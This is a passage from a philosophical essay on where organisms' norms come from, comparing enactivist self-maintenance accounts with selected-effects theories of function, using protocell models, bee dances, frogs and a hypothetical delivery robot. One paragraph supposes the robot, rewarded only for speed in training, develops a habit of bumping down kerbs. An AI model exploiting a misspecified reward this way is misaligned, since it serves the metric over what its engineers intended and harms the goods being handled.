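One could object that this norm is designer-imposed, because the modellers chose the reactions and set the constants so that the cell could settle into either a living state or a dead one. They also seem able to adjust the norm, as the resident adjusts the thermostat, since doubling the rate of decay would raise the minimum food a cell needs to survive from about 1.09 to about 1.55.

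However, the resident can turn the dial without changing anything else about the thermostat. Barandiaran and Egbert can move the boundary only by changing how fast the cell makes itself or breaks down, and that changes the cell. Once they have chosen the chemistry, it determines where the boundary lies. They had to solve an equation to find the figure of 1.09, and they could have got it wrong.

McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2025), in *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology*, found that people who model cells often leave the conditions for death undefined or stipulate them. In one simulation of *E. coli* exposed to antibiotics, for example, a cell dies when a hole in its wall passes a critical size. McShaffrey and colleagues call a limit extrinsic if the modeller imposes it and intrinsic if it comes from the system's own processes.

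The boundary at 1.09 seems much closer to the intrinsic kind. But the model still assumes there is a cell. A is a single number that represents a living thing only because the modellers say so. McShaffrey and colleagues discuss an example that assumes less, from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid by continually re-forming. The rules don't mention gliders, yet researchers have worked out from them which surroundings allow a glider to re-form and which destroy it. McShaffrey and colleagues acknowledge that doing the same for a real cell is still far out of reach.

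Neither of these simulations literally decays. When A falls, a computer stores a smaller number, and when A reaches zero, the computer works as well as before. So it would be a mistake to credit the norm to the program. The model supports only the conditional claim that if something really made and lost its own material at these rates, it would have these limits, regardless of what anyone wanted from it.

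### A cell that is blind to its own norm

Barandiaran and Egbert themselves raise the serious difficulty that the cell's steering responds only to F, not to A or to whether the cell is in danger. A safe cell therefore keeps climbing just as a dying one does. This works only because more food is always better in the model. McShaffrey and colleagues point out that real cells can die from too much of a common chemical as well as from too little. A cell that always climbed would keep swimming until it reached a lethal dose.

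The authors say that a system like this follows its norms "blindly", and they question whether it is an agent. Their model cell both establishes a norm and follows it, but the processes that establish the norm do not influence the behaviour that follows it, so the model only partly closes the gap between the two. They suggest making the steering sensitive to A, so that the state of the metabolism would affect how the cell swims, and they cite experiments showing that many species of bacteria do something similar. They add that this can work only if the boundary arises from the metabolism. A stipulated boundary does not affect the chemistry on either side of it, so the steering would have nothing to respond to.

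The cell probably isn't an agent on the 2009 definition. Barandiaran and Egbert concede in a footnote that a single self-producing reaction may be too little to make an individual, and they say that the surrounding food completely determines how the cell moves, so the cell is hardly the active source of the interaction. They offer the cell as a model of normativity alone. It does no better by the standard that Barandiaran and Rama proposed later, which requires goal-directed behaviour to start in relation to a goal, adjust to disturbances, and stop or persist depending on whether the goal has been reached. The direct climber's behaviour doesn't start in relation to a goal, and it continues after the cell is safe.

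The model is also limited by its simplicity. With only two variables, its normative field always points towards more food, whereas a real organism might have several viable regions and more than one way back. The cell's norms never change because its metabolism is fixed, whereas an animal exposed gradually to a poison can come to tolerate a dose that would once have killed it. Barandiaran and Egbert don't offer a general method for finding the normative field in more complicated systems.

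Barandiaran and Egbert also insist that norms are "virtual". A norm lies in what would happen to the cell under other conditions. Nothing in the cell's present state specifies it, and it doesn't cause anything. So it is fair to ask why the field counts as a norm. The equations have two stable states, one living and one dead. One could just as easily calculate the smallest fall in food that would kill a healthy cell, but nobody would say the cell ought to bring that about. Here they rely on an idea from Kant and Jonas, that a thing's norms come from whatever makes its existence possible. They use that idea to decide which state counts as success, so the calculation can't also be evidence for it.

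## Whether conditions of survival amount to an ought

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics* begins with someone who thinks she shouldn't drink another Dr Pepper because she has already had two. It is a plain fact that she has had two, but a conclusion about what she should do follows only if she also has some reason to limit herself. The enactivist argument has a similar gap. Enactivists start from a fact about a bacterium's chemistry, that it will fall apart unless it finds sugar, and conclude that it ought to find sugar.

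Facts about what an organism needs to survive give no reason to prefer its survival to its death. A technician who knows what a bacterium needs can keep a culture alive, and a doctor can use the same knowledge to kill an infection. Each derives an "ought" from the chemistry because each already wants something. The enactivist has to explain how the bacterium could have a goal of its own without wanting anything the way people do.

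### Flames and metal beads

A candle flame keeps itself going. Its heat melts the wax and vaporises the liquid that the wick draws up, and the vapour burns and gives off more heat. A hurricane does something similar with warm, moist air from the sea. Both have conditions of survival, but when someone blows out the candle, nothing seems to have gone wrong for the flame. Its conditions of survival look like mere facts about how long it lasts.

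Barandiaran excludes tornadoes because they have no division of labour and can't protect themselves. The flame is a slightly harder case, since melting the wax, drawing it up and burning it are different jobs. But the flame does nothing to keep itself burning when the wax runs low, and it doesn't make the wick that holds it in place, whereas the protocell's reactions produce the wall that encloses them.

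*The Challenge of Normativity*, by Barrett and two colleagues, discusses an inanimate system that maintains itself much better than a flame does. Benjamin De Bari, James Dixon and other ecological psychologists put metal beads in a shallow dish of oil and apply 26,000 volts. In under a minute, the beads link up into a branching tree that reaches the wall of the dish. The tree repairs itself after damage, moves towards sources of energy, changes shape to get round obstacles, and sweeps back and forth collecting charge from the surface of the oil. The experimenters suggest that it follows a simple norm, "behave so as to persist".

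The best reply is that the tree's persistence may be a side effect of how the system dissipates energy. When the tree forms, the system starts producing entropy much faster, which roughly means that it uses up the electrical energy faster. The tree's later movements also tend to increase this rate. Some physicists and psychologists think that a general law leads systems of this sort to increase it. If they are right, the tree would presumably break up when a different arrangement of beads would dissipate the energy faster.

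*The Challenge of Normativity* therefore asks what directs this tendency to keep the tree intact. The tree and the charges on the oil affect each other, but the tree has no effect on the voltage, the size of the dish or the thickness of the oil, which all affect it. If these fixed conditions do most of the directing, the tree survives because the experimenters happened to choose a helpful set-up. The article leaves open how much of the directing the tree does.

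Terrence Deacon, a biological anthropologist, proposes a model of a system that maintains itself. His "autogen" consists of molecules that speed up one another's production and yield a by-product that assembles into a shell, like the coat of a virus. The shell stops the molecules from drifting apart. Either the reactions or the shell's assembly would run to exhaustion alone, but together they limit each other and can rebuild the whole after damage. Deacon thinks real purpose requires this kind of intervention in what would otherwise happen.

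The autogen only partly satisfies Barrett and his co-authors. It directs its own processes, but it can do little except repair itself, so in that respect it is less responsive than the beads. Deacon says it has constraints that preserve it because molecular systems with such constraints lasted and became common. That explains the autogen's origin without requiring it to respond to better or worse.

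These replies exclude flames, and probably beads, by narrowing the class of systems that have norms. But each added condition is another fact, and anyone who doubts that an "ought" follows from a flame's persistence can also doubt that one follows from an autogen's. Enactivists have a stronger position if they claim only the norm they need, in the wide sense that applies to a weak heart, rather than a command or a reason that the system could consider. Not all enactivists think even this much will last. According to *Beyond Control* (2026), also in *Adaptive Behavior*, some people regard purposiveness as the core of enactivism, while others expect the mathematics of dynamical systems to replace talk of purposes.

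### Norms that only forbid

Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, argues that enactivists can't explain preferences among states an organism can survive, because the limits of viability rule out some states without ranking the rest. For example, a cat would survive sleeping on either the kitchen floor or a sunny windowsill, but she goes to the windowsill every time.

The founders of enactivism accepted this limit deliberately. In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch rejected the idea that organisms are optimal solutions to problems set by their environment, and held that a living thing only has to be good enough to continue. Weber and Varela later seemed to go further, interpreting self-maintenance as a kind of self-affirmation. Barrett finds it hard to tell whether they had abandoned the earlier view.

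He draws some awkward consequences from Di Paolo's account. On that account, a system in trouble aims only to restore itself, so if it ends up better organised than before, the improvement is an accident. It also seems to follow from Di Paolo's definitions that nothing a system does while it is safe counts as behaviour, so a cat's walk to the windowsill would not count if the cat were safe.

The normative field in Barandiaran and Egbert's model has no arrows in the viable region, so it doesn't show whether one viable state is better than another. Their equations partly answer that question. Suppose one cell has settled where the food level, F, is 1.4 and another where it is 2, both of which are viable. If the food then falls permanently by 0.4, the first cell is left with 1.0, which is less than any cell in the model can live on, and dies. The second is left with 1.6 and survives. The conditions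 of survival can therefore rank safe states by how large a setback a system could withstand in each. *The Challenge of Normativity* mentions a similar recent proposal by García and Barandiaran, in which a system maximises variables related to its viability.

This may cover the cat, if warmth saves her energy. It is less convincing for play, or for a person who prefers one piece of music to another. Barandiaran and Rama instead describe goals as attractors in the loop of sensing and moving, which are states, or patterns of states, that the loop tends to settle into. A habit could then have its own conditions of success. Barrett agrees that accounts of this sort, which give one organism several "selves", make the theory considerably richer. But he points out that each self still only needs to persist, so each adds another set of states to avoid. Other enactivists have turned to the philosopher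 Gilbert Simondon for norms of change and novelty, but have yet to define those norms.

Barrett also questions whether precariousness can ground what Jonas called "concern for existence". This seems to me the more serious problem for the enactivist—

that a system can be lost doesn't entail that its loss matters to it. A soap bubble is about as easily lost as anything, and it has no concerns.

*The Challenge of Normativity* tries to fill this gap by starting from human preferences and removing consciousness. Someone who feels uncomfortable in a chair starts to shift before she knows what is wrong or what would help. Her discomfort reflects only that some positions are slightly better than others, and it pushes her towards the better ones. A cell might do something similar without feeling anything.

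A cell couldn't track its viability directly, because viability depends on too many variables. Even people can't sense lethal radiation, though they ought to avoid it. But a cell could respond to a proxy, such as the level of food, that usually rises as its prospects improve. On the article's account, the tendency to follow the proxy must be both part of and directed by the processes that make up the individual. Bacteria whose metabolism influences their swimming may come close to meeting this condition.

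This account explains well how a cell could be sensitive to what is good for it. It explains concern less well, because it assumes that survival is good for the cell. Barrett and his co-authors also admit that they haven't ruled out that differences in value have to be felt.

### Being right and seeming right

In their 2013 conference paper *The only wrong cell is the dead one*, Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo deny that a solitary cell can follow norms. They imagine Manolo, a heavy smoker who is disposed to light a cigarette whenever he sees one. He stops after his doctor warns him that he will probably develop a lung disease. He still has the disposition, but a norm now restrains it. A bacterium also has dispositions, but nobody can correct it, and it has no norm to restrain them. They say its behaviour can succeed or fail but can't be correct or incorrect.

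Their main argument comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, and *Enactivism, action and normativity* (Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo, 2015) develops it at length. A teacher has taught a pupil to add, using numbers below 1,000. When asked for 1,000 plus 2, the pupil answers 1,004. He insists that he is doing the same as before, because he took the rule to be "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, and so on". If following a rule only meant acting on one's own interpretation of it, the pupil would be right, and so would anyone who gave any other answer. There would then be no difference between being right and seeming right, and so no rule.

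Heras-Escribano and colleagues think that enactivists leave no room for a bacterium to make mistakes, because they let its own perspective determine what sugar means to it. They add that an agent must be able to realise that it has gone wrong, and that agents acquire this ability when others correct them. An agent can then use the ability when nobody is watching. Robinson Crusoe can name the trees on his island and stick to the names because he grew up among people who taught him that what seems right may be wrong.

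De Pinedo has since withdrawn the objection as it applies to creatures that don't live in societies. In *Ecological Psychology and Enactivism* (2020), he argues that Wittgenstein excluded only rules that no more than one agent could ever follow, so a rule requires only that another agent in a similar position could act in a similar way to reach its goals. In his example, a power surge is bad for a toaster only in that its owner may have to buy a new one, whereas a frog that catches no flies dies even if nobody sees it.

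Barandiaran and Egbert's model counters a narrower claim in the 2013 paper, that failures caused by a cell's behaviour can't be distinguished from those caused by a hostile environment. A simulated cell in the model's futile region dies however well it swims, while one in the adaptive region dies only if it swims badly. A cell in the adaptive region can also swim the wrong way and then recover, so its behaviour can be wrong without killing it. In a paper on malfunction, Barandiaran uses the same framework to separate traits that work in the right direction but too slowly, traits that don't work in the right direction, and traits that do nothing.

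None of this makes a bacterium aware of its mistakes. Heras-Escribano and colleagues are probably right that it can't follow a rule as Manolo follows his doctor's advice. But they grant that the cell has conditions of success and failure, which is all that many philosophers of biology mean by a norm. There may also be cases between the bacterium and Manolo. *Animal Normativity* (2019) compares two modest accounts of what norms could be for other animals. One draws on Hannah Ginsborg's idea of primitive normativity, and the other suggests that some animals have thoughts about how things should be.

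De Pinedo still denies that norms are facts that science could describe. He appeals to G. E. Moore's point that people can all agree that something is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good. One can likewise ask whether what keeps a bacterium going is good for it. This shows that "keeps it going" and "is good for it" differ in meaning, but an enactivist can accept that. De Pinedo himself says that calling a place a better environment for a frog differs from saying that it is rich in some protein, even if the protein is what makes it better. He also insists that observers don't confer norms on the frog. Something about the frog must then distinguish it from the toaster, and self-maintenance is an obvious candidate.

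### Dying for something else

Survival does not seem to be the measure of all norms. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies of the injury. Prisoners have starved themselves to death for political causes. Each of these would be a failure if survival were the only standard. Yet most biologists would probably say something was wrong with a salmon that stayed at sea and never spawned, however long it lived.

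Survival and reproduction can conflict, as they do in salmon that die after spawning, but they usually go together, so they are easy to conflate. In a passage that *The Challenge of Normativity* quotes, Dennett begins with what simple replicators should do to keep replicating, then in the next sentence discusses entities that stave off their own dissolution.

An enactivist can reply that something larger than the individual is maintaining itself. This reply works fairly well for the bee, since her sting protects the colony, and a bee colony is a reasonable candidate for an adaptive system. But the norm then seems to belong to the colony, and the question was what the bee ought to do. The reply works less well for the salmon. Her eggs continue a lineage, but her descendants do nothing to sustain her, so she and they don't form a network of processes that keep one another going.

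The enactivist can explain the prisoner's fast by appealing to an identity made up of habits as well as to her bodily identity. Mojica (2021), in *The enactive naturalization of normativity*, looks for a way beyond norms of bare biological survival, and *The Challenge of Normativity* credits her with explaining complex norms through several overlapping or nested individuals. If the prisoner ate, she might lose the commitments that organise her life, which explains why her fast isn't simply a malfunction. However, those commitments depend on her body, so the fast preserves them for a few weeks at most. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends loses his commitments even sooner.

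It is more plausible that norms have more than one source. *The Challenge of Normativity* warns against assuming that even simple organisms have only one kind of norm. A single human movement can be better or worse for the person's health, finances and social standing, and it can also just feel good or bad. These standards often conflict. Survival would then be one source of norms among several. It might still matter in the prisoner's case, because she can sacrifice her life only if she has something to lose. If a delivery robot drove in front of a car to shield a child, the company would bear the loss.

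### Which versions of the argument survive

A candle flame keeps itself going, but that doesn't mean it ought to do whatever keeps it going. A sufficient condition for such an ought must require at least that the system make its own parts and direct its own behaviour. It also needs the premise, from Kant and Jonas, that a thing's continued existence is good for it. This is plausible for a bacterium, since "good for it" can mean very little here. But the premise doesn't follow from the chemistry, so a critic could reject it without being mistaken about how cells work.

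The argument best explains the simplest norms. It explains why a shortage of sugar is bad for a bacterium regardless of what anyone thinks, and how the bacterium can do badly and recover. Barrett and his co-authors defend roughly this claim about what they call norms of endurance. They leave open whether such norms are the most basic kind or can explain everything living things do. Norms of endurance don't explain why 1,004 is the wrong answer, or why the soldier should care about his friends.

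Some enactivists also treat self-maintenance as necessary for having norms of one's own. The salmon and the soldier count against the claim that each of an agent's norms must help it to continue, but not against the weaker claim that only a precarious, self-maintaining system can have norms of its own. The four-step argument doesn't establish that weaker claim, because its conclusion is that self-maintaining systems have norms, not that only they do. Even if a bacterium gets its norms from its precariousness, something else might get them from a history of selection or learning. The delivery robot's failure to maintain itself therefore doesn't settle whether it could have norms of its own.

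## How a history of selection gives a thing a function

A human heart pumps blood, thumps, and adds about 300 grams to its owner's weight, but only pumping is its function. The selected-effects theory explains the difference by what earlier hearts did. Animals varied in how well their hearts pumped, and those with better hearts tended to leave more offspring, which inherited similar hearts. Suppose animals with better hearts raise three offspring for every two that the others raise. If the two groups start out equal in size, animals with better hearts make up 60 per cent of the next generation and 69 per cent of the one after. Over many generations, hearts come to be as they are because earlier hearts pumped. Earlier hearts also thumped, but the thumping didn't help any animal have offspring.

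A heart that can't pump belongs to the same line of descent, so it still has the function of pumping, and its failure to pump is a malfunction whether or not anyone minds. By the same reasoning, an exact duplicate of a healthy heart that formed by accident would have no function. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, calls functions normative only in the sense that a thing can have a function it can't perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* likewise treats these norms as descriptive. The fact that hearts are for pumping doesn't entail, without further premises, that anyone ought to do anything. The selected effects theory therefore claims less than Jonas did, and the gap between "is" and "ought" is less of a problem for it.

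It can seem odd that pumping explains why hearts exist, since a heart has to exist before it can pump. *The Strangeness of Functions* calls this the problem of backwards causation. The selected-effects answer is that the pumping of earlier hearts explains why later ones exist.

A history of selection also separates functions from lucky benefits. Noses hold up spectacles, but that isn't why people have noses. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, discusses a subtler case in which chemical reactions make fruit flies smaller when they develop in the heat. Small flies dry out more easily. In one Middle Eastern population, the hot places are humid and the cool ones dry, so the flies grow large where they need to be large. Around Puerto Rico, the hot places are dry, so the same chemistry makes flies small where they need to be large. Godfrey-Smith denies that this chemistry has the function of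 adjusting size to dryness, even in the Middle Eastern population, because the flies would have it whether or not it helped.

Critics often point out that William Harvey announced the function of the heart in 1616, long before Darwin, so he can't have meant anything about natural selection. Garson answers that the theory may define functions the way chemists define water as H2O. People talked about water long before they knew what it was made of.

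### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

The modern version of the theory began with the philosopher Larry Wright in 1973. He proposed that the function of X is Z if and only if:

- Z is a consequence of X's being there; and
- X is there because it does Z.

Godfrey-Smith recalls that earlier definitions of function typically ran to six lines and four variables. The philosophers who proposed them thought that explaining a thing meant deducing that it exists, or at least showing that it probably does, but nobody can deduce that hearts exist from the need to circulate blood. Wright required only that an effect help explain why the thing is there. His formula also covers artefacts, such as the windscreen wipers in *Function and Teleology*, which are on the car because manufacturers put them there to clear water.

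But Wright's formula counts too many effects as functions. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a hose leaking chlorine. The gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, so on Wright's formula, releasing gas is its function. Wright later conceded a similar counterexample, in which a man grips an electrified pole and the current prevents him from letting go. He now requires the effect to be a "virtue", which for products of natural selection means that it is adaptive.

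The formula also has trouble with malfunction. If a heart can't pump, pumping isn't a consequence of its being there, so pumping seems not to be its function under the first clause. Karen Neander's 1991 definition omits that clause. In her account, an organ's function is whatever organs of its type did that contributed to the reproductive success of the organism's ancestors and their relatives, and so caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ.

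Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory of "proper functions" requires a thing with a direct function to belong to a lineage. Earlier members must have served as models for later ones and been selected for what they did. This rules out Boorse's leak, because no earlier leak gave rise to it, and also Godfrey-Smith's variant, a small rock that stays put in a stream only because it props up a bigger one.

Penguins' flippers descend from forelimbs that evolved for flying, yet nothing is wrong with a penguin that can't fly. So Godfrey-Smith counts an effect as a trait's function only if it helped to maintain the trait in recent selection. Once every animal has a good heart, there may be little to select among, although selection still removes harmful new mutations. Buller therefore distinguishes a strong version of the theory, which requires selection over alternatives, from a weaker one that doesn't.

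Biologists also use "function" to mean whatever a part contributes to some capacity of a larger system, a sense that Robert Cummins analysed. Godfrey-Smith accepts both senses and warns against merging them. A part can malfunction in Cummins's sense too, if it can't do what others of its kind do. But whether it counts as malfunctioning depends on which capacity someone wants to explain. A heart's thumping contributes to a doctor's ability to diagnose disease, so it has a function in a system that includes the doctor. This makes Cummins's sense less suitable for finding norms that hold regardless of an observer's interests.

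### Things that selection keeps without copying

Millikan's requirement of a lineage is hard to apply to learning. The philosopher of mind Fred Dretske argued that an inner state acquires the function of indicating something when, through learning, the state comes to control a movement because it indicates that thing. Godfrey-Smith notes that such a state fits Wright's formula but is hard to see as a copy of earlier states.

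Garson proposes dropping the requirement. On his account, a trait's function is the activity that contributed to its being copied more, or lasting longer, than its rivals within a population. His main example is competition among synapses, the connections between nerve cells. In experiments from the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that if a newborn kitten has one eye covered, most cells in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye, even after the cover comes off. The active connections seem to drive out the inactive ones. Disuse alone doesn't explain the change, because kittens with both eyes covered keep cells that respond to both. Garson concludes that the surviving synapses have the function of carrying visual information, since that is why they survived.

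This account risks giving functions to too many things. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks their hardness has a function. Garson replies that the rocks aren't a population, because how long one lasts doesn't affect the others. Neander then suggested a pile of rocks in which the waves make the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson admits that this case is trickier. He borrows John Matthewson's idea that each member of a proper population affects the prospects of many others, not just a few neighbours.

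This reply is not very satisfying, because a heap of rocks might meet the condition if it were stirred well enough. *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) defends the appeal to populations against several critics, while *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* (Roloff 2023) argues against extending the theory beyond things that are copies in some sense. This dispute matters for machines because training mostly alters and keeps a network's weights, without producing new networks from old ones.

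### Direct and derived functions

Millikan has another explanation of how new things can have functions. A thing has a direct proper function because of its own lineage, and a derived proper function because of the function of whatever produced it. In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff explains this with Millikan's example of the honeybee's waggle dance.

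A bee finds nectar to the southeast, returns to the hive and dances. Some mechanism in the bee produces the dance. Earlier mechanisms of this kind produced dances that matched the position of nectar and sent other bees there, and those bees brought nectar home. Selection favoured the mechanism for these effects, so producing them is its direct function. The mechanism has to produce whichever dance matches the nectar's location, rather than any one dance in particular, just as a chameleon's skin has to match whatever the chameleon is sitting on.

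Today that means a dance for the southeast. If no bee has ever danced for exactly this spot, the dance has no lineage of its own. It still has the functions of sending bees southeast and bringing in nectar, because the mechanism is supposed to do both by means of the dance. A dance acquires only those functions of its producer that lie further along the same chain.

If the mechanism goes slightly wrong and the bee's dance signals east, the dance still has a derived function, because Millikan requires only that the mechanism produce it in roughly the way such mechanisms worked when they succeeded. Roloff points out that without this leeway no belief could be false, since a belief-forming mechanism that worked exactly as it should would produce only true beliefs.

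Garson accepts the distinction but finds it a convoluted way to give functions to the results of learning. He thinks a rat's habit of pressing a lever for food has a direct function of its own. Roloff replies that derived functions only redescribe, for one occasion, the function that the producing mechanism already had, so they aren't an addition to the theory.

This disagreement matters mainly when a learning mechanism goes wrong, as in an example from Garson and David Papineau that Roloff discusses. Normally, a reward causes the brain to release dopamine, which strengthens the behaviour that led to the reward. Nicotine causes the release without the reward. Garson and Papineau hold that the strengthened wiring acquires the function of getting the smoker to seek nicotine, so a smoker who lights a cigarette is succeeding by that standard. Roloff holds that the wiring still has functions derived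 from the normal conditioning mechanism. Since that mechanism evolved to find real rewards, lighting the cigarette would presumably count as a failure.

### How artefacts get their functions

A technician at the courier company bends a piece of wire into a clip to stop a cable from rattling inside a delivery robot. Nobody has made such a clip before, so it has no lineage, and its function comes from her intention. For Millikan this is a derived function, because the intention has the function of bringing about what the technician intends. The clip has this function even if it snaps when the technician fits it.

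If the clip works, other depots may copy it. The later clips then exist because earlier ones stopped cables from rattling, so they also have a direct function. Usually, the two functions agree. But suppose the depots copy the clip because it happens to keep rain out of a socket, which the technician never noticed. A worker who makes a new one from the technician's original drawing may still intend it to stop the rattle. That clip's function is to stop the rattle according to the worker's intention, and to keep out rain according to the history of copying, and it can do one and fail at the other. Something like this has happened to pipe cleaners, which manufacturers now produce largely because people use them for crafts.

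Copying also helps explain why Vaesen's old car counts as malfunctioning. Vaesen appeals to the car's intended function. A selected-effects theorist can add that manufacturers kept making cars of that design partly because earlier ones started when someone turned the key. But Garson offers his version of the theory as an account of biological functions, and doesn't consider it a fault if it leaves out artefacts.

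Whether a function is direct or derived doesn't determine whether it is the thing's own or borrowed from a maker. The depots copied the clip because people wanted dry sockets, so even its direct function depends on what people wanted. The dance for the southeast has a derived function, but it derives from a mechanism in the bee, without any designer. To find out whether a function is borrowed, one has to trace its history and see whether a maker's purposes fixed what the thing is for.

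Suppose the engineers want their delivery robot to carry parcels quickly and gently, but they reward only speed during training, and the robot develops a habit of bumping down kerbs. If the habit's function derives from what the engineers intended the training to produce, the habit is defective by their standard. If training counts as a kind of selection that creates direct functions, the habit's function is to save time, and it does this well. The engineers would still have influenced that function by choosing what to reward, but their intentions would not determine it.

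### Learning, design and persistence

The philosopher Nicholas Shea brings these histories together in his 2018 book on representation in cognitive science. He asks which of a system's outputs count as successes that correct representation could explain. He proposes that, in many central cases, these outputs are the system's task functions.

To be a task function, an output must be robust and have the right sort of history. An output is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions. For example, a rat produces a robust outcome if it reaches a food tray from several starting points, in light and in darkness. An output has the right sort of history if someone designed the system to produce it or some process has stabilised it.

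Natural selection is one such process, and learning from feedback is another. If reaching the tray has brought the rat food, and this has made it more disposed to go there, then reaching the tray is one of its task functions, even if its ancestors never saw a tray. The definition requires only that the outcome contributed, through learning, to the disposition that now produces it, so there is no need to decide whether one run to the tray is a copy of an earlier one.

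Shea also allows an output to become stable by contributing directly to an organism's persistence. *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea*, a review of Shea's book, mentions his example of earthworms, whose churning makes the soil a better place for them to live. The historical theories come closest to enactivism here. However, Shea's definition restricts this route to organisms, so a delivery robot that finds its charger may have a task function through design or learning, but not because charging keeps it running.

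*Teleosemantics and Pluralism about Functions* argues that persistence can't set a standard. On its account, a process sets a standard only if it favours some outcomes over others because of their consequences. Natural selection does this when poorly adapted variants leave fewer offspring, and feedback does it when unrewarded responses fade. But when an organism merely continues to exist, there may have been no alternative outcomes for the process to select against. Shea could answer that an organism that had behaved otherwise would have died. That answer raises the same question that arose about flames, which is why persisting should count as success.

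### How function makes error possible

Teleosemantics uses functions to explain what mental states represent. Any theory of representation has to explain how a representation can be wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. If a state in her brain represented whatever caused it, it would represent cats or crumpled paper, and she would not be mistaken.

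If a state has a function, what it does can differ from what it is supposed to do. A heart that fails to pump is still for pumping, and a state whose function is to respond to cats can respond to paper. Millikan develops this idea by asking what has to be true for a representation to perform its function in the normal way. Bees that fly southeast in response to a dance normally bring back nectar only if there is nectar to the southeast. The dance therefore represents nectar in that direction, and it is wrong if the only nectar is to the north.

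The dance would be wrong even if no other bee ever corrected it. The past success of other dances sets the standard it fails to meet, regardless of how it seems to the dancer. This offers a reply to the argument from Wittgenstein that a solitary creature can't distinguish between being right and seeming right. Teleosemantics explains how the dance can be mistaken without showing that the bee can recognise her mistake.

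Roloff uses relational functions to explain how selection can give people concepts of things that did not matter to their ancestors, such as microwave ovens and democracy. If people have evolved a mechanism for forming concepts of whatever they encounter, then someone who learns about democracy acquires a new concept whose derived function is to collect information about democracies.

### Flies, food or small dark things

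PhilPapers' *Teleological Accounts of Mental Content* identifies a different problem as the main objection to these theories: functions may be too indefinite to settle what a state represents. The standard example is a frog that snaps when cells in its visual system respond to something small and dark moving across its view. This usually gets it a fly in a pond, but it also snaps at lead pellets that an experimenter flicks past it in a laboratory.

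Whether the frog has made a mistake depends on what its detector is for. If the detector is for flies, or for food, then it has misrepresented the pellet. If it is for small dark moving things, it was right, and the frog was unlucky that this one was made of lead. The history of selection doesn't obviously decide between these answers. In the ponds where frogs evolved, the small dark moving things were mostly flies, and the flies were food, so a frog's catch usually fit all three descriptions. The catch had the same effect on how many offspring the frog left, whichever description we use.

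Asking which property was causally responsible does not settle the detector's function, because more than one was. Earlier frogs survived because what they swallowed was nourishing, but the detector responded because something small and dark was moving, and it would have responded to a pellet in the same way.

Millikan determines what the signal represents by looking at the systems that use it. Snapping and swallowing helped earlier frogs only when there was food, so the signal represents food, and firing at a pellet is a mistake. Neander looks at the detector itself, which was selected for responding to things of a certain size, shade and motion. On her view, the detector is working properly when it fires at the pellet, and a physiologist who examined the frog would find nothing wrong with it. The detector could still err, for example if damage made it fire when nothing was there.

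Each view has a drawback. On Neander's, the detector succeeds when it responds to the pellet, even though the pellet is no good to the frog. Millikan's holds the detector to a standard it cannot check, since nothing in the frog's eye responds to nourishment as such. The detector could also have several functions arranged in a chain, responding to small dark things and thereby helping the frog to catch food, much as a heart pumps and thereby delivers oxygen. This works well for organs, which can have many functions at once, but less well for representations, because the same signal would then be both right and wrong about the pellet. A history of selection can thus show that something is subject to a norm while leaving the exact content of the norm in dispute.

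### The heart's function and the animal's norms

Neander's definition gives functions to the parts and traits of an organism, but not to the organism as a whole. It gives functions to a zebra's heart and to its stripes, which some biologists believe evolved to ward off biting flies. These parts and traits can fail to perform their functions, but the functions alone don't give the zebra something it is trying to do.

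A part's function also doesn't have to serve the whole. Garson suspects that the theory extends to selfish DNA, stretches of the genome that copy themselves and insert the copies elsewhere along the chromosome. Such a stretch could perform its function perfectly without benefiting the animal, so the standard it met would come from selection but wouldn't be the animal's own.

Behaviour comes closer to agency, since the whole frog snaps. But an organism can respond to its surroundings, for a reason that selection explains, without being an agent. Butlin borrows Dretske's example of the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. The plant must have some internal state that tracks the season and triggers the change, but calling it an agent is unappealing. Butlin thinks that having a function and having a goal are different ways of being subject to norms, and that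 hearts and image classifiers such as AlexNet have only functions.

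## Present organisation or past selection: where the two accounts disagree

On the selected-effects theory, a heart that stopped this morning still has the function of pumping, because earlier hearts were selected for pumping. Enactivists base norms on an organism's present organisation. A bacterium, for example, needs sugar because its own processes would run down without it. The two accounts agree about most traits, since whatever kept an animal's ancestors alive usually helps to keep the animal alive too. They disagree about what makes a norm hold now, and much of the disagreement arises because their proponents want norms to explain different things.

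### The charge that history is idle

Christensen and Bickhard (2002), in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, object that a function fixed by history makes no difference to what a system can do. Suppose two hearts are identical molecule for molecule, but only one has an ancestry. On the selected-effects theory, only that heart has a function, yet both would behave identically in the same body. Christensen and Bickhard call such functions epiphenomenal, meaning they have no effects. They accept explanations that cite distant causes, and past selection did help produce today's hearts, but they argue that this history gives a heart no power that an identical heart without it would lack.

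A selectionist can grant this and deny that it matters. On this view, a trait's function explains why it is there, and physiology explains how it works. Likewise, a mark on someone's arm is a scar only if a wound left it. A mark with another cause could look and feel the same, but knowing that a mark is a scar means knowing something about how it got there. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, report a stronger reply from some selectionists, who argue that a trait's present effects show only which of its contributions are useful, and that only history can separate its function from its accidental benefits.

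The objection that norms based on past selection are causally idle may also apply to norms based on present organisation. Barandiaran and Egbert, who base norms on present organisation, accept that the norms of their simulated cell don't cause anything. The heart's pumping keeps an animal alive, and both sides agree that pumping has effects. So the objection seems stronger if it is instead that someone who knows only a trait's historical function can't tell how much its failure matters to the animal that has it.

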